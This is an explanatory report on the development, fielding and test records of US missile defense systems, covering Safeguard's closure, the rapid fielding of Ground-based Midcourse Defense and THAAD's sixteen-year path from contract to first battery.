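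The cost is harder to establish. In 1969 the Pentagon estimated that equipment and construction for the first two sites would cost $2.1 billion. Spinardi puts the cost of the system at more than $30 billion in 2010 dollars. The figures are not comparable because the Pentagon's excludes research and uses the prices of the time.

### Closed within months

In February 1974, before the site was finished, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told Congress that it would run at full capacity for only one year. Pentagon witnesses confirmed that a Soviet attack could overwhelm it. The House voted to deactivate Safeguard on October 2, 1975, either one or four days after the site reached full capability, depending on which date is used. In November, the Senate also voted to deactivate it but keep the long-range radar. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the closure in February 1976, 315 days after the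 site first became operational by CSIS's count.

The Army removed the missiles within months, and the Air Force took over the radar in 1977 as a warning sensor. By then the treaty had ruled out any expansion, so even committed supporters struggled to justify the running costs of a single site that could stop at most 100 warheads.

### Building and deciding

The length of the program depends on where the count begins:

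| Starting point | Years to first operational capability (April 1975) | Years to full capability (September 1975) |
|---|---|---|
| First Bell study, March 1955 | 20.1 | 20.5 |
| Nike-X order, January 1963 | 12.2 | 12.7 |
| Sentinel decision, September 1967 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Safeguard announcement, March 1969 | 6.0 | 6.5 |

The U.S. Army's *SMDC History* article on the handover dates it to four and a half years after the first contracts, which places those contracts in about the spring of 1970. Construction and checkout up to April 1975 therefore took about five of the 7.5 years after the Sentinel decision. The first two and a half years were spent choosing the Boston site, abandoning it, changing the system's purpose and getting it through the Senate. The planners' 54 months was a good estimate of the construction time, but it left no time for the political dispute that came first.

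A faster decision would not have saved all of those two and a half years, because engineers were still developing the system. The prototype radar on Meck Island first tracked an ICBM in December 1969, and Bell delivered the software for the final tests there in May 1973. A Boston site finished in October 1972 would have had to open with unfinished software or wait for it.

The 12.5 years between the first study and the Sentinel decision are harder to divide between development and delay. Presidents chose not to deploy any system throughout that time, but the one they rejected in the early 1960s was Zeus. Development of the equipment that reached North Dakota began later, with contracts for Sprint and the Missile Site Radar in 1963 and work on Spartan and the long-range radar in 1966. Counted from those dates, the four main parts took about eight to twelve years to enter service.

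Indecision could slow the engineering directly, as it did with the long-range radar, the last to start. Pentagon research officials had expected to buy the radar almost off the shelf, so they saw no need to begin full development before a production order. But it needed an extensive redesign, and the late start left no time to build a prototype at Kwajalein. The Army had to finish testing the radar at the site it was meant to defend.

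## How was Ground-based Midcourse Defense fielded within two years of the order?

After the Army closed Safeguard in 1976, the United States had no defense against ICBMs for 28 years. President George W. Bush ordered a new one in December 2002, and by September 30, 2004 the Missile Defense Agency (MDA) had five interceptors in silos in Alaska. That took 21 months, compared with six years for Safeguard. MDA did it by using hardware that engineers had been developing since the 1990s, and by fielding the system before it had flown a finished interceptor against a target.

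### How the system works

Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) now has 44 interceptors, 40 at Fort Greely in Alaska and four at Vandenberg in California. According to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, each is a three-stage, solid-fueled rocket 1.27 meters in diameter, and the sensors and control centers that support them span 15 time zones. Each rocket carries a kill vehicle weighing about 55 kg on top.

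*Shielded from Oversight*, a critical study by Grego, Lewis and Wright (2016) for the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes how the system would respond if North Korea fired a missile at the western United States. Satellites, and radars in Japan or on Navy ships, would detect the missile within about a minute. Larger radars farther along its path, such as Cobra Dane in the Aleutian Islands, would then track the warhead and any decoys accurately enough to aim an interceptor, and crews in Alaska and Colorado would launch one or more. Once above the atmosphere, each interceptor's kill vehicle would find these objects with an infrared sensor and select one to hit. The sequence would take about half an hour at most.

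Safeguard's radars guided its nuclear interceptors all the way, but GMD's radars only bring the kill vehicle to the right region of space. The kill vehicle then has to identify the warhead and hit it on its own, so a small onboard fault can make the launch fail.

### The plan Bush inherited

Ground-based hit-to-kill interceptors were part of President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. According to CSIS, the first deadline for fielding them came in the Missile Defense Act of 1991, in which Congress called for 100 interceptors at one site by 1996. The Clinton administration then cut the homeland defense budget by more than half. In 1995 a new Republican majority passed a defense bill requiring a system that would cover all 50 states by 2003, but Clinton vetoed it.

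In 1996 the Clinton administration adopted a plan for a system called National Missile Defense. The plan, known as "3+3", gave the Pentagon three years to develop and test the system and, if the technology looked feasible, three more to deploy it. On that schedule, the system could be in place by 2003. It would start with 20 interceptors, enough to stop a few simple warheads, and grow to about 100 by 2005. In April 1997 the Pentagon set up a program office to carry out the plan.

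The schedule soon slipped. Some officials thought 2003 was too ambitious, and an outside review in 1998 warned against rushing. The Pentagon's program analysts suggested 2007, but Defense Secretary William Cohen, who wanted a missile defense soon, chose 2005.

In July 1998 a commission chaired by Donald Rumsfeld reported that US intelligence agencies had underestimated how soon other countries might build ICBMs. Soon after, North Korea launched a three-stage rocket over Japan. Congress responded in 1999 with a law that made it national policy to deploy a limited missile defense as soon as the technology allowed.

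Clinton planned to decide on deployment after three intercept tests. In the first, in October 1999, the kill vehicle hit its target. In January 2000 it missed after its infrared sensor's cooling malfunctioned, and in July it never separated from its rocket. In September Clinton left the decision to his successor, though development continued.

The ABM Treaty was a further obstacle because it allowed only one site. The existing site was in North Dakota, from which interceptors could not protect all of Alaska and Hawaii, so Clinton's planners had chosen Alaska instead. Officials consulted lawyers on whether pouring concrete for a radar in the Aleutians would break the treaty. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect on June 13, 2002. Construction at Fort Greely, Alaska, began the same month, as part of a "test bed" for the system. The Bush administration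 had reviewed a wide range of concepts and concluded that those inherited from Clinton were the most mature.

Bush signed the order to field the interceptors on December 16, 2002. Five days earlier, a kill vehicle had again failed to separate from its rocket, and the Arms Control Association reported that some Democrats in Congress strongly questioned whether the technology was ready. In the directive, *National Policy on Ballistic Missile Defense* (White House, 2002), Bush called recent test results "impressive", which was a fair description of the four tests before the failure, all of which had hit their targets.

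The text of Bush's order commits only to beginning deployment in 2004. CSIS describes the order as requiring a capability by the end of fiscal year 2004, in September, but that date was MDA's own target, which GAO reported the April after the order. The Pentagon announced up to 20 interceptors, and Rumsfeld, by then defense secretary, expected ten in 2004 and ten more in 2005.

At the Pentagon briefing, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *President Bush Announcement on Missile Defence Deployments, December 17*, a reporter remarked that the system was two years behind schedule. Rumsfeld disagreed, saying he had found no schedule when he took office, so "we may be off someone else's schedule" but not his. His answer in effect reset the schedule without a formal rebaseline. GMD reached limited operations seven and a half years after its program office was set up in April 1997, a year later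 than the original goal and a year earlier than Cohen's. However, the system that opened was a quarter of the first stage Clinton's planners had wanted, and it relied on an older radar instead of the new one they had planned to build in the Aleutians.

### What made it fast

By the time of the order, engineers had flown prototype kill vehicles at targets eight times and hit them five times. The fielded kill vehicle came directly from those prototypes. In 2014, the Pentagon's inspector general, quoted by Grego and colleagues, still described it as "the prototype design of 1998" with upgrades.

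The booster rocket was in worse shape. In July 1998 the prime contractor began building a three-stage booster from commercially available parts, which should have been quicker. It first flew in August 2001, about 18 months late, according to an August 2003 GAO report. On its second flight it drifted off course, and controllers destroyed it after 30 seconds. The contractor then brought in a second supplier, which offered a version of the Taurus Lite, a rocket that already carried satellites into orbit. Meanwhile, testers were launching kill vehicles on a slower two-stage substitute made from surplus Minuteman stages, which put less stress on the kill vehicles than the real booster would.

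MDA's main radar for the system was Cobra Dane, which had been collecting data on Russian missile tests. The hardware needed little work, but programmers had to revise the software because the radar had never processed data in real time to direct a weapon. MDA had no plans through fiscal 2007 to use Cobra Dane in its own intercept tests, because those tests would have needed targets launched from aircraft or ships. It hoped to check the radar by watching foreign missile launches. A radar better at telling warheads from decoys, mounted on a floating oil platform, did not reach the Pacific until 2006.

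GAO counted ten technologies that the first version of GMD depended on. It considered a technology mature once a nearly final prototype had worked in realistic conditions, and in mid-2003 it judged that two had reached that stage, the kill vehicle's infrared seeker and the fire control software. GAO expected three others, including the kill vehicle's guidance and its ability to pick out a warhead, to mature in a single flight test planned for early 2004. MDA fielded the system on schedule but did not attempt that test until February 2005, about a year late and four and a half months after fielding, when the interceptor failed to leave its silo.

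In January 2002, Rumsfeld exempted missile defense from most of the Pentagon's process for major weapons, which would normally have prevented fielding within two years. In that process, the Joint Chiefs of Staff approve a requirement, officials compare ways of meeting it, and the design goes through development and testing before full production starts. Rumsfeld let MDA set its own requirements, review its own performance and start or cancel programs without outside approval. He also told it to use prototypes and test equipment to provide an early capability before completing operational tests, which are trials under combat-like conditions.

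The exemption had several practical effects:

- MDA paid for the interceptors from its research budget, which is subject to less oversight than money for procurement.
- A weapon normally returns to the standard rules when it is ready for initial production. MDA's defenses count as one enormous program, so Grego and colleagues doubt that GMD could ever reach that point by itself.
- By law, a major program may make only a small number of weapons until the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) has reported on whether they work. In the account of *What are the Prospects, What are the Costs?*, testimony by critics of the program, MDA avoided this by describing the interceptors as "fielded" test assets that it had not "deployed".

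Rumsfeld told reporters in 2002 that he would rather not use terms such as "initial capability" and "deployment", because they have strict meanings in the Pentagon.

The exemption probably saved at least two or three years. An interceptor of the fielded type first struck a target in September 2006 and first destroyed one in September 2007. Under the normal rules, MDA could hardly have fielded the system before then, although it might have run the tests sooner if it had needed to pass them first. The 2007 date that analysts suggested to Cohen was close to this estimate.

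### What opened, and when

In September 2004, MDA's director, Lieutenant General Henry Obering, declared "limited defensive operations" with the five interceptors at Fort Greely and the upgraded Cobra Dane radar. By the end of the year there were eight interceptors, six in Alaska and two in California, rather than the ten Rumsfeld had expected. The Congressional Research Service dates the initial capability from these eight, three months after Obering's declaration, counting from the first full set of equipment rather than the start of operations.

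There was no ceremony. The Washington Times (2004) reported in December that the Pentagon had moved "quietly and with little fanfare".

MDA met the deadline partly by delivering less than planned. In March 2006 GAO found that the agency had fielded an initial capability but fallen short of its original goals. The contractors for its seven main programs had overspent their 2005 budget by about $458 million, or 14 percent, mostly on GMD.

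### Better than nothing?

Rumsfeld argued mainly that the country had no defense against ballistic missiles, and that a limited one would be "better than nothing". He also thought the military would learn by operating the system, much as the Army had argued for Nike-Zeus. He pointed to the Predator drone, which American forces were using in Afghanistan before it had completed its tests, and to the many early failures of the Polaris missile. He said other countries would know exactly what the system could do, so a limited capability would deter them only to that extent. Bush (2002), in *Statement Announcing a National Missile Defense Initiative*, called the first capabilities "modest".

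Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, who ran MDA at the time, told Congress that intelligence about foreign missiles changes constantly, so designing the system against a fixed threat could cause delays throughout the program each time the intelligence changed. He preferred to build what the available technology allowed and improve it in two-year steps. GAO, often described as a critic of the program, endorsed much of this approach in April 2003. It had found that projects succeed most often when they grow in stages and keep their requirements flexible.

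GAO objected to the deadline, which led MDA to break its own rule that technology should work before engineers build it into a system. GAO wrote that the agency could always believe it was in an emergency, and that nobody had ever shown that proving the technology first takes longer. Grego and colleagues argued that the exemptions had not produced a working defense quickly, and that officials who overestimated the system might take risks in a crisis that they would otherwise avoid.

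A test record cannot settle whether a weak defense is better than none, because that depends on how likely an attack is and how leaders behave once they have the defense. But on whether the rush damaged the resulting system, the evidence favors the critics. Auditors within MDA found that the interceptor's design had "uncertain reliability and service life", according to a GAO report quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2006). In 2014 Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said that investigators of the test failures were finding "a lot of bad engineering, frankly", and he blamed the hurry to field something. Vice Admiral James Syring, MDA's director at the time, agreed that the program had cut its design cycle short and that a full one could have avoided some of the failures.

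### Twenty intercept attempts

The table counts each flight test once. The dates and most of the causes come from the Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021), and the table also includes the December 2023 test.

| Period | Attempts | Hits | Causes of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1999 to December 2002 | 8 | 5 | Sensor cooling malfunctioned (January 2000); kill vehicle did not separate from its rocket (July 2000, December 2002) |
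| December 2004 to February 2005 | 2 | 0 | Interceptor did not launch because of a software setting (2004) and a silo support arm that did not retract (2005) |
| September 2006 to December 2008 | 3 | 3 | None, though the 2006 hit was a glancing blow |
| January 2010 to July 2013 | 3 | 0 | Assembly error (January 2010); guidance error in the last seconds (December 2010); kill vehicle did not separate (2013) |
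| June 2014 to December 2023 | 4 | 4 | None |
| Total | 20 | 12 | |

In August 2021 MDA claimed 12 successes in 19 attempts, but its list for the same date shows eight failures in 19 attempts, which leaves 11 successes. MDA probably counted a 2019 test with two interceptors as two hits. Raytheon, which makes the kill vehicle, seems to count the same way, since it called the December 2023 hit the program's 13th in a statement in Aerotech News. The record is therefore 13 of 20 by MDA's method and 12 of 20 by counting tests.

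Grego and colleagues would also exclude the September 2006 test from the successes, because the kill vehicle struck the mock warhead without destroying it. Michael Gilmore, a later head of DOT&E, scored the test "a hit, but not a kill". MDA's records, however, list the flight as a data-collection test with no requirement to intercept, and GAO counted it in 2007 as GMD's first successful intercept since 2002. In the ten attempts since 2006, which used interceptors of the fielded type, GMD has hit seven times, or six if a hit must destroy the warhead to count.

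These percentages are a poor guide to how the system would perform in a real attack. In the first test, in 1999, data from the test range guided the interceptor close to the target before the kill vehicle took over. As late as 2016, testers knew the timing of each attack in advance and had not tried a tumbling warhead, a convincing decoy or a target with the range of an ICBM. But the pooled record includes failures whose causes MDA has since repaired, so it may understate how well a current interceptor would perform in a test.

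### The failures of 2010 and 2013

MDA had installed nearly all of the 24 interceptors it planned to build with the original kill vehicle before an interceptor of the fielded type first destroyed a target, in September 2007. Some of that kill vehicle's parts were already obsolete by then, and the agency had started work on a replacement, the Capability Enhancement-II, in 2005. It also began installing the new version before testing it, in January 2010 according to Grego and colleagues.

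The new kill vehicle failed its first test that same month because Raytheon had left out a lockwire, a small part. The failure ended the test before a more serious problem could appear. That problem caused a second interceptor to fail in the final seconds of a December test. Vibration from the kill vehicle's thrusters disturbed its guidance unit, so it miscalculated where the target would appear on its sensor. Engineers had seen signs of this effect in eight earlier tests, going back to 2001, and the new version's guidance unit was more sensitive to it. Ten of the 30 interceptors in the silos carried the new kill vehicle, which had never hit a target.

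MDA stopped deliveries. At first it could not reproduce the vibration on the ground, and Boeing, the prime contractor, had to build a new test facility. A repaired kill vehicle flew without a target in January 2013, and another hit a target in June 2014. GAO put the cost of the failures and the refit at $1.98 billion. The first test of the new version had cost $236 million.

An interceptor with a refurbished version of the original kill vehicle failed in July 2013, when the kill vehicle did not separate from the rocket. MDA blamed a battery leak that caused the voltage to fluctuate. The Pentagon's developmental testing office was not convinced this was the definitive cause.

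One recurring problem was that the kill vehicles were hard to build. Each had more than 1,800 unique parts, took about 130,000 steps to make, and was assembled by hand. Taking one apart, repairing it and putting it back together typically took at least a year, so MDA could not quickly correct a fault across the fleet unless the fault was in the software.

### From 30 to 44

The Bush administration had planned 44 interceptors, but the Obama administration stopped at 30. It reversed that decision in March 2013, weeks after a North Korean nuclear test, when Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered 14 more by 2017. Eight were to go into a new missile field at Fort Greely and six into an older field that needed refurbishing.

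MDA installed the 44th interceptor in November 2017, within the deadline. Adding 14 interceptors of an existing type at an existing base had taken four years and eight months, more than twice as long as installing the first five. Much of the difference resulted from the earlier haste, since MDA could not resume deliveries until it had found and repaired the guidance fault. The agency nevertheless continued to accept known defects. After the June 2014 test, inspectors found that wiring in all of the newer kill vehicles was vulnerable to corrosion that could make them fail, and MDA decided to accept the risk.

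The program was also slow to replace the oldest kill vehicles. In 2019 the fleet had 20 of the original type, 16 of the second and eight of an improved version of the second. The original type had last destroyed a target in 2008 and had failed its next test.

### Since 2014

The four most recent tests all succeeded and were harder than earlier ones. GMD first hit a target with the speed and range of an ICBM on May 30, 2017, 12 years and eight months after it began operating. The Washington Times reported that Syring called the result "a critical milestone for this program".

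In March 2019, MDA tested firing more than one interceptor at a warhead, as it would expect to do in combat. Wasserbly reports in *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says* that two interceptors left Vandenberg about 50 seconds apart and flew at a single ICBM-class target launched from Kwajalein, the atoll where Nike-Zeus and Safeguard were tested.

On December 11, 2023, a crew from the Army's missile defense brigade fired an upgraded interceptor at an intermediate-range target. Alabama Today's *Missile Defense Agency announces a successful test kill of a ballistic missile* reports that the kill vehicle separated from its rocket during the second of three stages. Early release lets the defense engage a threat sooner, although The War Zone's *This is exactly how the latest ballistic missile defense test worked* notes that the Missile Defense Agency has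 not disclosed how much sooner. The test added this option but did not repeat the hardest case, a target with the range of an ICBM.

### What the system can do now

Outside experts have long disagreed about what to do with GMD. In 2012 a National Research Council committee, which Congress had asked to examine missile defense, called the system "deficient" on all of the committee's principles for a cost-effective defense and recommended redesigning the interceptors, the sensors and the concept of operations. As the Union of Concerned Scientists reported at the time, the council still called for expanding ground-based defense, while acknowledging that decoys could defeat it.

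DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, has become more positive about GMD. In 2016 Grego and colleagues could cite it for the view that GMD had not demonstrated an operationally useful capability. In *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, which covers fiscal year 2025, the office says GMD has demonstrated that it can defend the country against "a small number of ballistic missile threats employing simple countermeasures" with ranges above 3,000 km, if the full network of sensors is working.

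That is close to what Clinton's planners wanted from the first stage in 1996, but DOT&E has large reservations about it. Tests have included only a limited variety of realistic decoys, jamming and numbers of incoming missiles, and MDA often designs a flight test to demonstrate one new feature rather than to resemble combat. Foreign missiles are also changing faster than MDA can build targets and computer models to represent them. In fiscal 2024 MDA also stopped funding the digital model that DOT&E considers necessary for a full assessment.

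In December 2024, DOT&E rejected MDA's overall test plan because it lacked the resources for future flight tests. Funding for new test ships has since resolved one of the main reasons for the rejection, but the ships will not be fully ready until fiscal 2030 and 2031. DOT&E lists no GMD intercept attempts in fiscal 2025. The closest event was a June 2025 exercise in which GMD simulated a shot using tracking data from the new radar in Alaska.

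## Why did THAAD need sixteen years from contract to first battery?

The Army gave Lockheed the main contract for Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) in September 1992 and activated the first battery in May 2008, 15 years and 8 months later. The time divides into four periods:

| Period | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 1992 to April 1995 | 2 years 7 months | Engineers designed and built the first interceptors |
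| April 1995 to August 1999 | 4 years 3 months | Eleven flights, including eight intercept attempts and two hits |
| August 1999 to November 2005 | 6 years 4 months | No flights, while engineers redesigned the interceptor |
| November 2005 to May 2008 | 2 years 6 months | Tests of the new interceptor and production of the first battery |

In the 1990s the Army wanted a THAAD prototype that it could send to war while testing continued, roughly the approach MDA later took with GMD. It never got that prototype, and the attempt made the interceptor harder to test.

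### What THAAD does

THAAD protects troops, ports and cities in a region from short- to intermediate-range missiles, which fly up to about 5,500 km. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) System* (2026), a battery has about 90 soldiers and six truck-mounted launchers, and its interceptors can reportedly reach targets 150 to 200 km away. THAAD defends a larger area than Patriot, the Army's shorter-range system.

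The battery's radar can search out to about 1,000 km. The crew loads targeting data into an interceptor just before launch and updates the data in flight. The single-stage rocket burns out and drops away, a protective shroud opens, and the kill vehicle homes in on the target with an infrared seeker. THAAD can hit targets high in the atmosphere or just above it, at altitudes up to about 150 km. At those heights, a chemical or biological payload should do little harm on the ground.

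### A prototype for emergencies

The idea for THAAD dates from 1987. The first funded study ran from January to October 1989, according to Watkins-Lang's Army chronology, *Behind every success there is a history*. Three companies began concept work in 1990. The program became urgent during the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at American troops and Patriot performed badly against them. When the Army awarded the contract in 1992, it planned to deploy THAAD in the mid-1990s, according to Pike's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1998).

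The plan included an early version of THAAD, called the User Operational Evaluation System, to let soldiers influence the design and give commanders something to use in an emergency. Congress required it by law, with a deadline of fiscal 1998. It was to have 40 interceptors, four launchers and two radars, and by 1996 the Army had everything except the interceptors.

GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1996) criticized the plan to buy 40 interceptors. The Army intended to commit the money after seven of 14 planned flights, provided that one interceptor had hit a target guided by THAAD's own radar. Entering the next stage of development required three hits, so the Pentagon demanded less evidence to buy interceptors for war than to continue developing them. The contractor's price for the interceptors had also risen from $80 million in 1992 to $165 million.

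In 1995 the general counsel of the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization (BMDO), MDA's predecessor, ruled that research money could pay for the interceptors only if the Army intended to test them. In response, the THAAD office wrote a test plan but recommended against carrying it out.

GAO advised the Pentagon to wait for tests with soldiers in early 1998 before buying the interceptors, which would still have produced a prototype by late 2000. The Pentagon refused because it would then miss the deadline set by law. The interceptors missed their targets for so long that the Pentagon canceled the purchase. A battalion formed at Fort Bliss, Texas, in 1995 to operate the prototype never received any interceptors.

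### Six misses and two hits

The first three flights, in 1995, tested the rocket, controls and seeker before the eight intercept attempts. The causes come from Watkins-Lang and a September 1999 Congressional Research Service summary.

| Date | Planned intercept | Result | Cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 13, 1995 | Above the atmosphere | Miss | Software error in the onboard electronics |
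| March 22, 1996 | High in the atmosphere | Miss | Fault as the booster separated, when a lanyard malfunctioned and reset the computers |
| July 15, 1996 | High in the atmosphere | Miss | Problems in the infrared sensor overloaded the processor, so it could not identify the target |
| March 6, 1997 | High in the atmosphere | Miss | Steering thrusters did not work properly |
| May 12, 1998 | High in the atmosphere | Interceptor lost during boost | Short circuit in the booster's steering mechanism |
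| March 29, 1999 | High in the atmosphere | Miss, by 30 meters or less | A steering thruster failed |
| June 10, 1999 | High in the atmosphere | Hit | |
| August 2, 1999 | Above the atmosphere | Hit | |

The cause of the sixth miss is less certain than it appears in the table, because testers lost contact with the interceptor about a minute into the flight. The Congressional Research Service dates that test a day later than GAO and the Army do.

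The first five failures each had a different cause, always in the missile. Lopez reported in 1998 that Lieutenant General Lester Lyles, who ran BMDO, said the radar, launcher and control system had been trouble-free.

### The warning to Lockheed Martin

In May 1998, after the fifth miss, the Army's contracting officer sent Lockheed Martin, as the company was now called, a "cure notice", a formal warning that its failures were endangering the contract. The notice could have led to termination. Lockheed Martin offered to take on some of the financial risk, and in July it signed a contract change that could cost it up to $75 million.

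Lockheed Martin's first penalty, $15 million, came due after the miss in March 1999. The company would owe another $20 million if it did not have two hits by July 16, and two further penalties of $20 million depended on a third hit. It did not get its second hit until August 2, but it did not pay. A BMDO spokeswoman had told Taxpayers for Common Sense (1999) that the Pentagon had moved the deadline to "late July, early August" for internal reasons. The Pentagon then canceled the remaining flights of that phase, including the tests on which the last two penalties depended.

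### What the Welch panel found

In 1997, BMDO and two senior Pentagon officials asked a panel of 16 experts to study why missile defense tests failed so often. Larry Welch, a retired Air Force chief of staff, led it. The panel examined THAAD, a new Patriot interceptor, a Navy system and the national missile defense program that became GMD. Its warning about Clinton's "3+3" plan was part of a wider argument that rested largely on THAAD.

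The panel delivered its report in February 1998, when THAAD had missed in all four of its intercept attempts. According to *Panel Criticizes U.S. 'Rush' To Deploy Missile Defense Systems* (Cerniello, 1998), the panel concluded that the perceived urgency of fielding defenses had led officials to accept too few tests, scheduled too close together. THAAD's original plan had 20 flights in two years, and managers had cut the number to 13 to keep the deployment date. The panel also judged that hit-to-kill technology was not yet mature enough for operational weapons.

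The panel found that the failures came from parts of the missile that engineers usually consider low-risk. In *Rush to Failure*, Peters (1998) quotes its list of causes: poor design and fabrication, weak discipline in ground checks, and "pressures to move on to the next step". THAAD's managers had flown interceptors without completing ground tests of the components. They had also run tests in parallel to save time, when it would have been better to find and fix one fault before looking for the next.

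The panel put some of the blame on officials, who it thought misunderstood the purpose of development tests. They treated a single success as grounds for a major decision, such as using an option to buy operational missiles. The Army planned to do this with the 40 prototypes, and the panel recommended dropping the requirement for them. It called the pattern a "rush to failure" and argued that attempts to save time had delayed deployment.

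The report was unwelcome in Congress, where a House committee had just voted 45 to 0 to spend an extra $147 million on speeding up missile defense. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Blasts Anti-Missile Defense Program*, Republican defense experts replied that the urgent need justified unconventional methods. Spring (1998), in *The ABM Treaty--Not Political Pressure*, argued that the threat of attack was driving the schedule, not politics. That may be so, but it does not answer the panel's point that hurrying had delayed the defense, whatever the reason for the hurry. The ABM Treaty does not explain THAAD's trouble well, since the treaty did not cause its thruster failures and the Clinton administration had certified the program as compliant.

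### Was it the rush?

The dates do not support the simplest version of the panel's argument, that the flights came too fast. The original plan allowed only a month between flights, which reviewers had already objected to in 1994, but the actual gaps between the six misses ranged from about three months to fourteen. The two hits came after the shortest gaps, ten weeks and then less than eight.

Extra time between flights could not help much, however, because Lockheed Martin had built all the hardware except the seekers by 1996. After the fifth miss, engineers spent ten months retesting the components, but an unreliable one still caused the next flight to fail. DOT&E had warned that retesting a part is no substitute for building it properly.

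The workmanship was bad. GAO reported in June 1999 that debris had got into components such as seeker parts during manufacture. DOT&E blamed quality control for four of the first five failures, all but the software error. In February 1994, more than a year before the first flight, Army auditors had listed 11 ways the contractor was breaking its contract's quality rules, and a second audit in 1996 found the problems unresolved. Between the contract award and July 1995, the company cut its quality assurance staff by two thirds.

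A tight schedule does not require a company to do that. The contract probably mattered as much as the schedule, because it paid Lockheed its costs plus a fixed fee regardless of how the missile performed. The Army left out a performance incentive because it considered the technical risk low. The contract for THAAD's radar did include incentives, and the radar worked. A single comparison between a radar and a missile isn't conclusive, but it suggests that haste alone was not enough to cause the failures.

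The evidence best supports the panel's view on the prototype. The Army wanted interceptors it could take to war, so engineers gave them fewer instruments and test points that were harder to reach. This made faults harder to find on the ground and to diagnose after a flight. Lockheed Martin's chief engineer for THAAD told GAO that better ground testing would have caught at least some of the problems. He had reason to prefer that explanation to poor workmanship, but the Army's project manager also called the prototype a distraction.

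The test record reflects better on hit-to-kill than the panel's assessment did. Faults in ordinary parts spoiled the tests before they could show much about whether the kill vehicle could home in on a warhead. Two reviews in 1997 found the interceptor's design sound, according to Flight International, and the interceptor hit the target the first two times that everything worked.

The panel was largely right about THAAD, if "rush" means the decision to design and build a deployable weapon before tests had shown that the missile worked. Two more misses after the panel's report gave its judgment some support as a forecast.

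### Starting again

The Pentagon had wanted three hits before moving to the next stage of development, but after the second, in August 1999, it decided to go ahead. This looks like the same habit that Welch's panel had criticized 18 months earlier. The decision was easier to defend this time because the next stage would use a redesigned interceptor with all-new parts, and more flights of the old interceptor would have revealed little about the new one.

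Lockheed Martin received the new $3.97 billion development contract in June 2000. Under the redesign plan GAO had described the year before, the new interceptors would carry better test instruments, and flights would be about three months apart.

Flight tests did not start for more than five years. *Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD)*, the fiscal 2004 assessment by the testing office DOT&E, attributed delays to repeated shifts of money within the budget and to a factory explosion in 2003, which forced the program to find a second maker of rocket motors. The contractor also switched the thrusters to a more stable fuel, and the system then failed its cold-weather specification. The office doesn't say how long each problem delayed the program. Some of the gap was deliberate, since the contractor was doing the ground testing that the first program had skipped.

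The redesigned interceptor flew on November 22, 2005, without a target, and made its first hit in July 2006. It has not missed in a test since. The tests became harder over time:

| Date | What was new for the redesigned interceptor |
|---|---|
| October 2007 | Hit above the atmosphere |
| June 2008 | Warhead that separates from its rocket |
| March 2009 | Two interceptors fired at one target |
| October 2011 | Two targets at nearly the same time |
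| October 2012 | Medium-range target |
| July 2017 | Intermediate-range target |
| August 2019 | Launcher placed far from the rest of the battery |

Defense Industry Daily's *THAAD* counts 16 successful intercepts in a row up to the 2019 test. Lockheed Martin's product page, *Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD)*, gives an intercept rate of 100 percent, which leaves out the 1990s tests. The run of 16 seems to begin in 2006, so the full record is 18 hits in 24 attempts. The 100 percent rate is the better predictor of how the present interceptor will perform, because the early failures came from different hardware.

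Neither figure includes the tests in September 2006, September 2008 and December 2009, when the target failed and the crew did not launch. These "no tests" did not count against the interceptor's record, but they delayed the program. DOT&E's *Terminal High-Altitude Area Defense (THAAD)*, covering fiscal 2008, also reports that a restructuring to save money had pushed the next four tests back by more than six months.

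The Army activated the first battery before most of the tests in the table. As of 2004, nobody had planned a dedicated operational test. Soldiers operated the equipment in the March 2009 flight, which was partly an operational test. In the formal initial operational test in October 2011, they deployed a battery overseas and ran the whole battle themselves. DOT&E's *THAAD*, covering fiscal 2011, noted that the Army would formally accept its first two batteries before anyone had tried the system against longer-range targets. THAAD's fielding was still much more cautious than GMD's. The redesigned interceptor had hit all four of its targets by the activation ceremony.

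### Early or late?

Accounts of THAAD sometimes say that it was due in 2012 and arrived four years early. Whether that is fair depends on which schedule it refers to, because the program had many:

| When officials held the plan | First fielding |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Mid-1990s |
| Before the 1996 changes | Fiscal 2002 |
| 1996 | 2006 |
| Early 1997 | Fiscal 2004 |
| Spring 1998 | 2006 |
| June 1999 | Third quarter of 2007 |
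| September 1999 | Fiscal 2005 |
| 2004 | Fiscal 2009 |

The planned fielding date moved earlier twice, in 1997 when the Pentagon added $722 million and in 1999 after the two successful intercepts, and both times it later slipped again. THAAD beat the 2012 date but missed every date set in the 1990s, the first by more than ten years. Four years before the ceremony, the official date was already fiscal 2009, so the 2012 date may refer to a later stage, such as a complete system in Army hands.

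The unit the Army activated in 2008 was also less than a full battery. Lockheed Martin's *First Battery Of THAAD Weapon System Activated At Fort Bliss* (2008) lists 24 interceptors and three launchers, half of today's standard, that the unit would receive to prepare for fielding of the full system from 2009. The Army's formal acceptance slipped from fiscal 2010 to fiscal 2012, and Defense Industry Daily puts the official initial operational capability at 2013. THAAD took about 16 years from the 1992 contract to reach its first unit and about 20 to be officially ready. Measured from the first study in January 1989, it took 19 years to reach the first unit and 24 to be officially ready.

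### In combat

THAAD first destroyed a missile in combat in January 2022, when the United Arab Emirates used it against a Houthi missile aimed at an oil facility. American batteries have since fired far more interceptors in defense of Israel. Military Times' *‘Race of attrition’* (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that they fired 100 to 150 during the war with Iran in June 2025. Globes' *Are there sufficient interceptors for the Iran war?* reports a Congressional Research Service figure of 92 interceptions in the same war. Both figures could be right if crews often fired more than one interceptor at a missile.

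The second war with Iran, which began in February 2026, used up much more. By August the military had fired nearly 80 percent of its prewar stock, according to Cohen, Sciutto and Britzky (2026), in *US military has used up nearly 80% of key missile interceptors*. Estimates of that stock range from about 450 to 530 interceptors.

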